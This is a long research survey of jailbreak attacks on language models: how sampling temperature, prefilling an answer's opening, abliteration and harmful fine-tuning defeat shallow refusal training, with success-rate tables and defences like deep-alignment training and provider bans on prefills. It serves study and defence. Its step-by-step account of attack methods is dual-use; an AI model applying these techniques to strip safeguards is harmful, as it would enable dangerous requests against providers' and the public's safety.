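Sampling settings change how often a model gives an unlikely opening to its response, without changing the model itself. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model has only two possible openings, a refusal with a probability of 99% and an agreeable one with a probability of 1%. The agreeable opening's probability rises to 9.1% at temperature 2 and falls to 0.01% at temperature 0.5. An attacker needs 69 tries for an even chance of seeing the agreeable opening at temperature 1, but only about 7 at temperature 2.

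Two other settings remove improbable tokens altogether. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches p. With top-p at 0.95, the refusal in this example reaches that threshold alone, so the agreeable opening never appears and a test would record no unsafe responses.

In 2023, researchers found that changing decoding settings alone could draw harmful answers from open-weight models that otherwise refused. *Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack* (2024) followed up by combining a prompt attack with different decoding settings. At temperature 1, the attack succeeded on every request against both Llama 2 and ChatGPT. However, a request counted as jailbroken at that temperature if any of three answers was harmful, so part of the gain may have come from the extra tries.

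Temperature matters less when a prompt attack is already strong. In *Jailbroken* (2023), the three best attacks on GPT-4 succeeded on 74% to 84% of requests at temperature 1, and the pattern was much the same when the model always chose the most probable token. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) reports that higher temperatures raised attack success on most models. It cites Qwen2.5-32B as a markedly fragile model, but that model's rate rose only from 87.4% to 90.1%. A rate that high leaves little room for a larger increase.

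Results on temperature are less consistent for weak attacks. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested attacks on models under different assigned personas. For one attack, success rates differed most between personas at temperature 0 and converged as temperature rose, while another attack showed the opposite pattern. All the rates were between 0% and 18%, too low for firm conclusions about temperature. The paper also notes that earlier jailbreak studies used temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1, so some differences between published results may be due to temperature settings.

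The clearest effect is on the reliability of tests. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), refusal decisions flipped 7.8% of the time at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. A single answer agreed with the verdict from several answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but 90.3% at temperature 1. The paper recommends at least three samples per request. Three samples are enough to settle whether a model usually refuses, but they would rarely reveal a safeguard failure that occurs once in a thousand answers.

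### What providers allow in 2026

The largest providers have been withdrawing both kinds of control from their newest models. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probability settings unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so customers of those two models get neither control. The guide does not cover GPT-6.2. Earlier, in the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a customer reported an error message that ruled out log-probabilities for reasoning models, although GPT-5.1 still returned some.

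The Gemini API changelog from Google (2026) lists temperature, top-p and top-k as deprecated from 21 July, meaning that Google advises against using them and may remove them. The evidence on log-probabilities comes mainly from customers. The forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* includes an error message stating that Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support them. Another thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash doesn't return them either, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. When a developer, LossFunctionary, asked in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* about their absence from Google's newer interface, the reply was "working as intended". Since 18 September, Google has limited the 2.5 models to customers who were already using them, so a new customer could not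 repeat the JULI test on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Anthropic's API did not return log-probabilities in the 2024 and 2025 tests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), version 1.0 of its Python SDK, the library Python programs use to call the API, dropped temperature, top-p and top-k from its message functions on 20 August. This change to the library doesn't by itself prove that Anthropic's servers reject the settings. Anyone running an open-weight model still gets every token's probability at each step and can choose any sampling settings.

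These restrictions also affect outside testers. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) ran its search on local models and used only text output from GPT-4o, because OpenAI might stop returning log-probabilities in later releases. The researchers could not set temperature to 0 on OpenAI's o1, and its filter blocked the same request on some runs but not others, so they repeated blocked queries three times before recording a refusal. A developer can read the probability of an agreeable opening directly, but under the 3/n rule, a tester without log-probabilities must draw about 3,000 answers to a request and find none that opens by agreeing before concluding that fewer than one answer in 1,000 does.

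## How prefilling the answer defeats refusal

An attacker can build an answer from log-probabilities only if the model will continue text that the attacker supplies. Supplying that text, called prefilling, is an attack on its own and doesn't require log-probabilities. Engineers also use "prefill" for an unrelated stage, when a server processes a prompt before generating anything.

Software developers have ordinary uses for prefilling, and Anthropic used to encourage it in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for API customers. A customer whose program needed JSON, a structured data format, could start the answer with an opening brace so that Claude would skip its usual introductory sentence. In a role-play, a customer could start each reply with the character's name to keep Claude in role through a long conversation. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Prefill-Based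 Jailbreak*, a study of the attack on hosted models, that prefilling is useful because models often fail to follow several instructions in one prompt, and a fixed opening constrains the output more reliably.

### Why a forced opening works

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, the largest study of prefilling so far, describe the difference in terms of the first token that the model chooses for itself. The sign ~ means that the model draws the token from the distribution on the right:

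ordinary answer: y₁ ~ P( · | request)

prefilled answer: yₖ₊₁ ~ P( · | request, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ)

Here y₁ is the first token of an ordinary answer, and ŷ₁ … ŷₖ are the k tokens the attacker has fixed. Refusal training mostly makes a refusal likely at the very start of an answer. When the attacker prefills the answer, the model starts generating at position k + 1, after text that already looks like the start of a helpful answer, and a refusal is unlikely to follow such text.

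Suppose a model opens with a particular agreeable sentence once in 1,000 tries, and gives a harmful answer 90% of the time after that opening. Without prefilling, an attacker gets a harmful answer this way with probability 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, about once in 1,100 tries. Prefilling the sentence raises the 0.001 to 1, so 90% of tries succeed. Prefilling therefore helps the attacker most against models that almost always refuse at the start. It doesn't change the 90%, so a model that often switched to refusing partway through an answer would resist it.

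Prefilling can defeat refusal even when the model's internal activations still indicate that the request is harmful. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested whether the prefilled opening misleads the model about what the user wants. The study used four small open-weight models and a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activations whether a request is harmful. On the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a short agreeable prefill cut the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The probe gave the requests the model now answered an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 for refused requests and 0.055 for harmless ones.

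Part of this result is true by construction. The model processes the request before the prefilled words, so they cannot change the activations that the probe reads. The finding is that the model complied even though the harm signal was already strong.

In a second experiment, Kwon used a base model, which has had no safety training, and blocked the early part of the answer from attending to the prefilled words. Harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left them at 64%. This suggests that much of the prefill's effect comes from language models' basic tendency to continue a text the way it began, and has little to do with safety training. The main experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and the attack was weaker on two larger ones. Qwen2.5-7B still refused 24% of requests under the same prefill, and Phi-3-medium, with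 14 billion parameters, refused 15%.

Prefilling doesn't change the request, so a filter that checks only the request gives the same result with or without a prefill. Prefilling thus defeats refusal training but not a good input filter. An attacker can get past both by also disguising the request, and Kwon's guarantee covers only attacks that leave the request unchanged.

### A test of 50 open-weight models

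People who download a model face no input filter and can prefill the answer with any text. Struppek and colleagues measured how much prefilling helps them, using 50 models from six developers. Their main test set was ClearHarm, which contains 179 unmistakably harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used 23 prefilling strategies, none adapted to a particular model, and made five variants of each for every request. That made 115 prefilled attempts per request and 20,585 per model.

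Two other models judged the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard rated from 0 to 5 how much each answer would help with the harmful purpose, and a rating of at least 4 counted as a success for the attacker. Qwen3Guard labelled each answer harmful or not. The main results count an attack as successful only if both judges flagged the same answer. Neither judge saw the prefill, so the attacker's own harmful wording could not count towards a success.

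The researchers report two success rates: the share of requests on which the best single strategy succeeded in at least one of its five variants, and the share on which any of the 115 attempts succeeded. For a fair baseline, they sent every request 115 times without a prefill and divided the answers into 23 groups of five. Taking the best of 23 groups inflates the baseline's success rate in the same way that taking the best of 23 strategies inflates the attack's. Giving both the same number of tries avoids the imbalance that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised.

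The table gives results for some of the largest models on ClearHarm.

| Model | Best group of five, no prefill | Best prefill strategy | Any of 115 tries, no prefill | Any of 115 prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 23.5% | 91.1% | 67.0% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 100% |
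| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prefill in the reasoning | 0.6% | 17.3% | 0.6% | 25.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 14.5% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 100% |

With the best single strategy, the success rate was 74% for GLM-4.7 and above 90% for four of the others. The paper's summary also puts Qwen3-Next Instruct above 90%, but the detailed results give 87.2%. The effect is clearest in Kimi-K2-Thinking. Sending each request 115 times without prefills produced harmful answers to fewer than one request in ten, while the same number of tries with prefills produced harmful answers to every request, so repetition alone can't explain the difference.

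Larger models were not safer against prefilling. Without a prefill, size seems to help within the Llama 3 family. The best group of five succeeded on 64.2% of requests against the 1-billion-parameter model and on 23.5% against the 405-billion-parameter model. With the best prefill strategy, the rates were 87.2% and 91.1%, so the larger model lost its advantage. In one family, the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, the larger versions were more vulnerable. The share of requests on which some prefill succeeded rose from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 84.4% at 235 billion.

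Prefilling also helped with base models, which have little refusal training to defeat. Against Qwen3-Base 14B, the best prefilling strategy raised the success rate from 33.5% to 89.4%. Base models continue text and often drift away from the question, but an opening on the right subject keeps them on topic. This fits the result Kwon obtained by blocking attention. A rise in success after prefilling therefore does not measure only how much refusal the attack removed.

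The success rate depended heavily on the choice of prefill. Across six large models, a short generic agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average, while one that named the subject of the request succeeded on 47.1%. The three best strategies used more elaborate openings and averaged between 67% and 74%. Strategies that garbled the text, for example by reversing words or scattering punctuation through them, did badly. A tester who tries only the generic agreement would wrongly conclude that many of these models resist prefilling.

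Prefills gave broadly similar results on a second request set, StrongREJECT, but the baselines differed. Its 313 requests cover subjects such as disinformation, hate and non-violent crime. Against DeepSeek-R1, the best strategy succeeded on 66.8% of these requests, and at least one prefill succeeded on 90.1%. Without prefills, the best group of five succeeded on 17.3%, compared with 53.6% on ClearHarm. DeepSeek-R1 thus answered plain questions about weapons much more often than its StrongREJECT results would suggest.

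### Reasoning models that partly resist

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the final answer, which gives an attacker two places to put a prefill. Struppek and colleagues normally put it at the start of the reasoning. With DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen models, the harmful material then appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, often as orderly instructions or working code, and the final answer was frequently a refusal. The researchers counted these cases as successes, which is right when the attacker runs the model and can read everything it writes, but would overstate the danger of a hosted product that hides the reasoning from customers.

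GPT-OSS-120B was one of two models in the table that resisted prefilling noticeably better than the rest. When its reasoning was prefilled, it usually wrote that the request was not allowed and then refused, and all 115 prefills combined succeeded on only a quarter of the requests. But the person running the model can also leave the reasoning empty and prefill the final answer. Skipping the reasoning without prefilling any text raised the success rate over 115 tries from 0.6% to 29.6%, and adding prefills raised it to 100%. GPT-OSS's resistance therefore comes mostly from its reasoning, which an attacker with the weights can skip.

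The evidence that Qwen3-Next Thinking resists prefilling is weaker than its 32.4% attack success rate suggests, because that figure depends heavily on requiring both judges to agree. The best strategy succeeded on 87.7% of requests when judged by GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone and 97.2% when judged by Qwen3Guard alone. The judges must often have flagged different answers or rated different strategies highest. If either judge is roughly accurate alone, this model is nearly as vulnerable as the others. The evidence that GPT-OSS resists prefilled reasoning is stronger, since the best strategy succeeded on only 19.6% of requests when judged by GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone.

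The researchers then wrote prefills to suit each of the two models. They read each model's responses to borderline requests outside the test set and imitated the way it normally began its reasoning. They did little tuning.

| Model | Best general strategy, prefill in the reasoning | Tailored prefill in the reasoning | Tailored prefill, reasoning cut short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.3% | 92.2% | not reported |
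| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 32.4% | 54.8% | 83.8% |

These results suggest that the 23 general strategies are not a worst case. For GPT-OSS, one tailored prefill did far better than all 115 general ones at the same position. An attacker willing to study one model briefly should expect results closer to the tailored figures.

### What the attacker gets

A successful attack is less dangerous if it makes the model less capable. To measure this effect, Struppek and colleagues prefilled answers to harmless questions from MATH-500, which covers mathematics, and GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. With no prefill, GPT-OSS-120B had an accuracy of 96.2% in mathematics. The three generally most successful strategies, which skipped its reasoning, reduced this to between 58.5% and 78.8%. The tailored prefill, which kept the reasoning, reduced it by only 4.8 points and also produced longer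 harmful answers, averaging 2,912 tokens compared with 1,754 for the general strategies. Most strategies reduced the mathematics accuracy of the two Qwen3-Next models little or not at all.

Skipping the reasoning matters less to an attacker who wants facts than to one who wants a problem solved. The ClearHarm requests are mostly for general information. The researchers did not test specialised technical requests, on which a model without its reasoning might do much worse, and they did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

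The paper compares prefilling with abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove the internal direction that carries refusal. Given five tries per request, the abliterated models answered 98.3% of ClearHarm requests for GPT-OSS-120B, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 78.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The paper describes this as roughly equal to the success of all the prefills together, although the prefills had 115 tries per request in total. The best single prefill strategy, which also had five tries, reached 90.5%, 87.2% and 32.4%, so abliteration did better on all three models, and by a wide margin on Qwen3-Next Thinking.

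GPT-5.2 compared pairs of successful answers, one from prefilling and one from an abliterated model, for clarity, completeness and depth. It preferred the prefilled answer in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, but the abliterated model's answer in 85.8% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The researchers used each method's best answer to each request, which favours prefilling because it had far more answers to choose from. Even so, an attacker who can only prefill gets much of what abliteration offers without editing the weights.

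### Prefilling through a provider's API

Prefilling a hosted model requires the provider's permission. Li and colleagues chose six models whose APIs allowed it in early 2025 and tested them on the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench. One prefilling attack used the same opening for every request. In the other, a second language model rewrote the opening after each failure until a judge model counted the attack as successful or the attempts ran out. They also ran ReNeLLM, an established attack that disguises the request by rewording it and placing it in an invented scenario, both alone and combined with the rewritten openings. The rates below are based on the judge model's verdicts.

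| Model | Disguised request only | Fixed prefill | Rewritten prefill | Disguised request and rewritten prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 81.5% | 57.1% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.6% | 91.0% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.4% | 48.7% | 87.8% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 72.9% | 36.5% | 85.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | 4.0% | 12.2% | 85.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.7% | 12.1% | 22.7% | 76.9% |

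The fixed opening had only one try per request, so some of the improvement from rewriting comes from trying again. The results for the two Claude models are more informative. Prefilling alone did much worse on them than disguising the request. Claude's answers under the attack often stopped after a few words, and Li and colleagues suspect that a separate filter cut them off. Yet adding a prefill to a disguised request raised the success rate from 63.7% to 85.8% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 37.7% to 76.9% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One plausible reason is that the disguise gets the request past whatever checks it, and the prefill then prevents the model from refusing. Testing prefilling alone would have made these two models look safe against it.

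Anthropic has since retired both models, so nobody can repeat the test through its API. FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed that prefilling is not always the easiest attack, even where a provider allows it.

### Providers that refuse prefills

A provider assembles the model's input on its own servers, so it can reject any request that ends with an unfinished reply. Li and colleagues noted that OpenAI did not support prefilling in its models after GPT-3.5 Turbo. Anthropic later withdrew it with Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model explains that letting developers start a response for the model to finish had been "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June, return an error to any customer who tries prefilling.

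The withdrawal of prefilling inconvenienced customers less than it would have a year earlier. On 29 January, a week before Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic had finished testing structured outputs on its existing models. This feature guarantees that an answer fits a format the customer specifies, which was the main everyday reason for prefilling.

A customer can still invent earlier turns of a conversation, including complete replies in which the model appears to have helped with something harmful, and then ask for more. Anthropic calls this a full-turn prefill, to distinguish it from the partial-turn prefill that it withdrew. The difference follows from the formula:

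partial turn: yₖ₊₁ ~ P( · | request, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ)

full turn: y₁ ~ P( · | invented history, request)

An invented history can make refusal less likely, but the model can still refuse because it chooses the first token of its new reply. Anthropic therefore describes this full-turn version of prefilling as less powerful. Anthropic found Opus 4.6 still vulnerable to this version, though less so than other models.

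This finding comes from an automated audit in which one model played the attacker against each target in about 2,400 investigations, covering many kinds of misbehaviour. The auditing model and the grader were both versions of Claude Opus 4.5 without the usual refusals. The system card charts the scores for full-turn prefills but does not give the numbers. The comparison is the developer's own and hard to check. The company's admission that a weakness remains is more credible than the ranking, because it was reporting a flaw in its own product.

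Anthropic let the auditing model keep using partial-turn prefills on Opus 4.6 because they help draw out information about the model. It told the grader not to count behaviour after such a prefill towards many of the scores, since no customer could produce it. This is sensible for estimating misuse through the API, but the same scores would understate the danger if someone stole the weights, because the thief could prefill freely.

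Since September, Anthropic has also restricted some invented histories. Claude Fable 5.1 returns its reasoning in blocks that customers send back in later turns. For accounts created since 31 August, the API rejects a block if anything before it has changed. This check would not catch an invented history that contains no reasoning blocks.

Some other providers still allowed partial-turn prefills in 2026. DeepSeek's API accepted them in the test of V4-Pro, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash continued supplied text in the attack that estimated probabilities by sampling. In February, Struppek and colleagues wrote that several provider APIs supported prefilling. These observations may be out of date, since a provider can end support with a single change to its servers.

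Blocking prefills does not protect an open-weight model, because whoever runs a copy controls the text it continues from. The defence has to come from training the model to stop and refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer.

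## How deep refusal training goes

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few output tokens and leaves the rest of the answer close to what the base model would write. Refusal training therefore usually can't make a model stop partway through a harmful answer. They call this shallow safety alignment and use it to explain why refusal is defeated by prefilling, searches for prompts that elicit an agreeable first word, unusual sampling settings and small amounts of fine-tuning.

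### Comparing the trained model with its base

Given the same text so far, a trained model and its base model each assign a probability to every possible next token. KL divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

KL divergence = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the trained model's probability for token x, q(x) is the base model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The result is zero when the two models give every token the same probability.

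Suppose a harmful request has only two possible first tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. The trained model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the base model 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.2) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.8), or about 1.54. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the trained model might give two possible next words probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the base model 0.70 and 0.30, for a divergence of about 0.006.

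Qi and colleagues ran this comparison on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They took the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI and paired each with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens of these answers than later on. Two models will also agree wherever the next word is obvious, so low divergence late in an answer doesn't by itself show that refusal training is shallow. But prefilling shows that the low divergence matters here, because the trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the researchers supplied more opening tokens.

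Qi and colleagues also tried the reverse, forcing base models to begin their answers with a stock refusal. Llama 2's chat version opens with one of two such phrases on 96.1% of the HEx-PHI requests, so the phrases are easy to copy. With a refusal opening, the share of requests that Llama 2's base version answered harmfully fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma's base version, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Base models' tendency to continue a text the way it began works for refusals too. The opening accounts for most of the difference in safety between base and trained models. The paper's conclusion that it makes a base model as safe as a trained one is slightly too strong, since the trained models gave no harmful answers with the same openings.

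### Why training affects the first tokens most

Qi and colleagues attribute shallow refusal training to the training data, since people who write example answers don't begin to help with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the answers a model writes itself. If the model always opens with a refusal, it never reaches the later part of a harmful answer, so it receives no penalty for what it would write there. In the extreme case, training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the rest of the answer certain once that token is in place, so the model looks perfectly safe until someone prefills that token.

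Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why refusal training can stay shallow. The usual training loss for a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, and it pushes up the token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p. A base model that gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.1 gets a push of 0.9. Once the refusal is under way, the model may give the next word 0.95, and the push falls to 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove that training stays shallow if the base model's probabilities approach 1 after some position. The probabilities they measured were closer to 0.5, so the theorem describes a tendency and later tokens still get some training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another reason, that early tokens influence every later prediction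 and so get training signal from many terms of the loss.

### Training models to refuse partway through

If the training data cause the problem, different data should help. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 harmful requests, each paired with both a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse immediately, and otherwise it learned to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness.

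| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string added to the request, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised string added to the request, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

After the repair, the share of the model's answers that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The repair worked best against prefilling, the attack it imitated, and optimised strings still succeeded on almost one request in five. The prefills in this test were shorter than the longest ones in the training data.

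Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested prefills of up to 2,500 tokens in *Any-Depth Alignment*. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused 47% to 61% of requests with Qi and colleagues' repair, depending on the test set, and almost none without it. Claude Sonnet 4, which they describe as strongly deep-aligned, refused fewer than 25% after only 100 tokens. They counted a refusal when a stock phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, which would miss a model that becomes harmless without explicitly refusing. Even so, the repair lets the model refuse after longer harmful prefills, though refusal still depends on their length.

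Lyu and colleagues found a second gap by letting the model begin a refusal and then inserting a short harmful passage at a random point inside it. This requires the same access as prefilling. The table gives the attack's success rates on HEx-PHI for Llama 2 7B Chat after three kinds of additional training, with harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

| Additional training | Prefill, 25 tokens | Prefill, 100 tokens | Passage inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Passage inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
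|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusal after a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Refusal after a harmful passage at any point | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The second row shows Qi and colleagues' method. The method in the third row trains the model on whichever of 32 random positions makes a harmful continuation most likely. Its gains on passages inside a refusal are large, but it does no better than the second row against prefills. Again, each method does best against the attack used in its training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reorders preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, into stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, the staged training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training, averaged over three models.

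*Any-Depth Alignment* also proposes a defence that needs no retraining. Chat models process a marker at the start of each of their turns, and refusal training teaches them to refuse right after it. Software can insert the same marker mid-answer, let the model write up to 20 tokens on a side branch, and stop the answer if a refusal appears. This brought Claude Sonnet 4 back above 95% refusal after 500-token prefills. A simple classifier reading the model's activations at the inserted marker stayed near 100% up to 2,500 tokens on all the open models tested. So the activations still contain a signal of harm deep into an answer, but that signal isn't linked to refusal. Someone running a downloaded model can leave the software out.

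*ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps safety concentrated in one place but moves it to an explicit decision that the model writes before its reply. Its experiments confirm that this decision controls the reply, and the method closes the sampling route that defeats ordinary shallow training, which is an improvement. The decision's control over the reply also implies a weakness against attackers who can prefill the model's output, since they could write the decision themselves.

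### Limiting change to the first tokens during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the opening tokens fastest, so Qi and colleagues tried holding those tokens close to the original model. Their training loss multiplies the usual push on each token by a weight:

weight = 2σ(β × [ln p(original) − ln p(tuned)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the tuned model makes a token more likely than the original did. A larger β makes it shrink faster. If fine-tuning raises the probability of an agreeable word from 0.001 to 0.1, the weight falls to about 0.0002 with β = 2, which almost stops learning on that token, but only to about 0.77 with β = 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

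After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers to 88.9% of requests under the ordinary loss and 4.6% under the constrained one. For Gemma, the figures were 81.6% and 1.9%. Llama still learned useful tasks under the constrained loss. Its score on a database-query task was 98.5%, compared with 99.1% under the ordinary loss, though the drop was larger on school mathematics, from 41.7% to 37.4%. The experiment strongly supports the hypothesis, because the harmful examples were the same and the main difference was how much fine-tuning could change the model's predictions for the first five tokens. The constrained loss is a suitable safeguard for a provider that runs the fine-tuning itself, but an attacker with the weights would use the ordinary loss.

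### Attacks that leave the opening refusal in place

Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, show what a defence of the first tokens misses. They split the chance of a harmful answer into two parts:

p(harm) = p(harm | refusal) × p(refusal) + p(harm | no refusal) × p(no refusal)

Most fine-tuning attacks with harmless-looking data reduce the chance that the model opens with a refusal. The researchers' attack keeps the refusal and raises the chance that harmful content follows it. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on HEx-PHI. The researchers estimated the conditional figures by forcing the model's opening, so the rows do not multiply exactly.

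| Fine-tuning | Opens with a refusal | Harmful after a refusal | Harmful without a refusal | Harmful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 3.7% | 87.0% | 8.7% |
| Learns to open by agreeing | 13.0% | 3.0% | 86.3% | 56.0% |
| Learns a new, obedient identity | 17.3% | 5.0% | 87.3% | 73.0% |
| Kazdan and colleagues' attack | 85.7% | 65.0% | 87.3% | 56.0% |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.7% | 78.0% | 97.3% | 96.0% |

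The first row is what Qi and colleagues would predict. Before any attack, the model already gives a harmful answer 87% of the time if it doesn't open with a refusal. The second and third attacks do little more than remove the refusal, so Kazdan and colleagues could block them by letting the original model write the first 15 tokens and the fine-tuned model the rest. This defence cut the two attacks' success by 71% on average, but the new attack still succeeded on 29% to 60% of requests. Qi and colleagues' constraint has the same weakness in principle, because it only loosely constrains the later tokens.

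The last row shows a second problem with defending only the opening. Training on 5,000 openly harmful examples damaged the model's behaviour after a refusal as well. Qi and colleagues used only 100 examples, so their success may not extend to an attacker with much more data.

In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) examined how fine-tuning attacks damage refusal inside the model. They divide refusal into three stages: recognising that a request is harmful, producing a refusing opening, and completing the refusal without slipping into harmful content. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat separately on two sets of ten examples, one containing harmful requests with answers and the other teaching the model a new identity. Both attacks raised the model's average harmfulness from about 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale.

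The two attacks worked differently inside the model. In the original model, a simple classifier could tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the activations from about the 14th layer onwards. Training on harmful examples sharply weakened that signal beyond the 19th layer, while the identity attack left it nearly unchanged. Both attacks made agreeable first words more likely, but training on harmful examples suppressed words such as "Sorry" about twice as strongly as the identity attack did.

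Both attacks damaged the third stage, finishing a refusal. When Leong and colleagues forced the attacked models to begin with refusals of up to 50 tokens, the models still gave unsafe answers about half as often as they did without a forced opening. In Qi and colleagues' test, starting the Llama 2 base model's answers with a few words of refusal cut its rate of harmful answers to between 3% and 24% of the earlier level. The requests and graders differ, but the attacked models appear to have been worse at finishing a refusal than a model that had never learned to refuse. If so, fine-tuning did more than remove a thin layer of safety training.

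The two studies reached conflicting results on the identity attack. Leong and colleagues found that it damaged refusal completion more than harmful examples did, while Kazdan and colleagues found that the model almost always stayed safe after a refusal. Kazdan and colleagues used a newer model, thousands of examples instead of ten, and a different grader, and any of these could explain the difference. The type of attack alone therefore isn't enough to predict how deep the damage goes.

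### What the hypothesis still explains

The hypothesis describes ordinary refusal training well, and it explains both prefilling and searches that aim at a single agreeable token. It is an incomplete guide to defence, because protecting the opening tokens stops attackers who change the opening, but an attacker who can fine-tune the model has other options.

It also provides little evidence about disguised requests, where refusal fails because the model does not treat the request as harmful. Deeper refusal might still help with these. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that activations right after the prompt separated harmful from harmless conversations poorly, but that activations at a marker inserted later separated them better as the answer grew. A model able to refuse midway would have a second chance to recognize a harmful request it missed at the start.

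Depth can also refer to how widely refusal is spread through the network. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) start from findings that a few thousand neurons carry much of a model's refusal behaviour. They gradually switch off those neurons while training the model to refuse without them. The resulting models were much more resistant to attacks that delete neurons and also to some prompt attacks, with success rates falling by up to 90%. Their threat model excludes harmful fine-tuning, so the results do not show whether spreading refusal more widely would protect against it.

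### Whether reasoning adds depth

Reasoning before the final answer might help a model detect a harmful request that it would otherwise answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether the reasoning affects refusal. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, generated five reasoning traces for each, and sampled five answers from each trace. Answers to the same request often varied between traces but were much more consistent within one trace, so the reasoning influences refusal.

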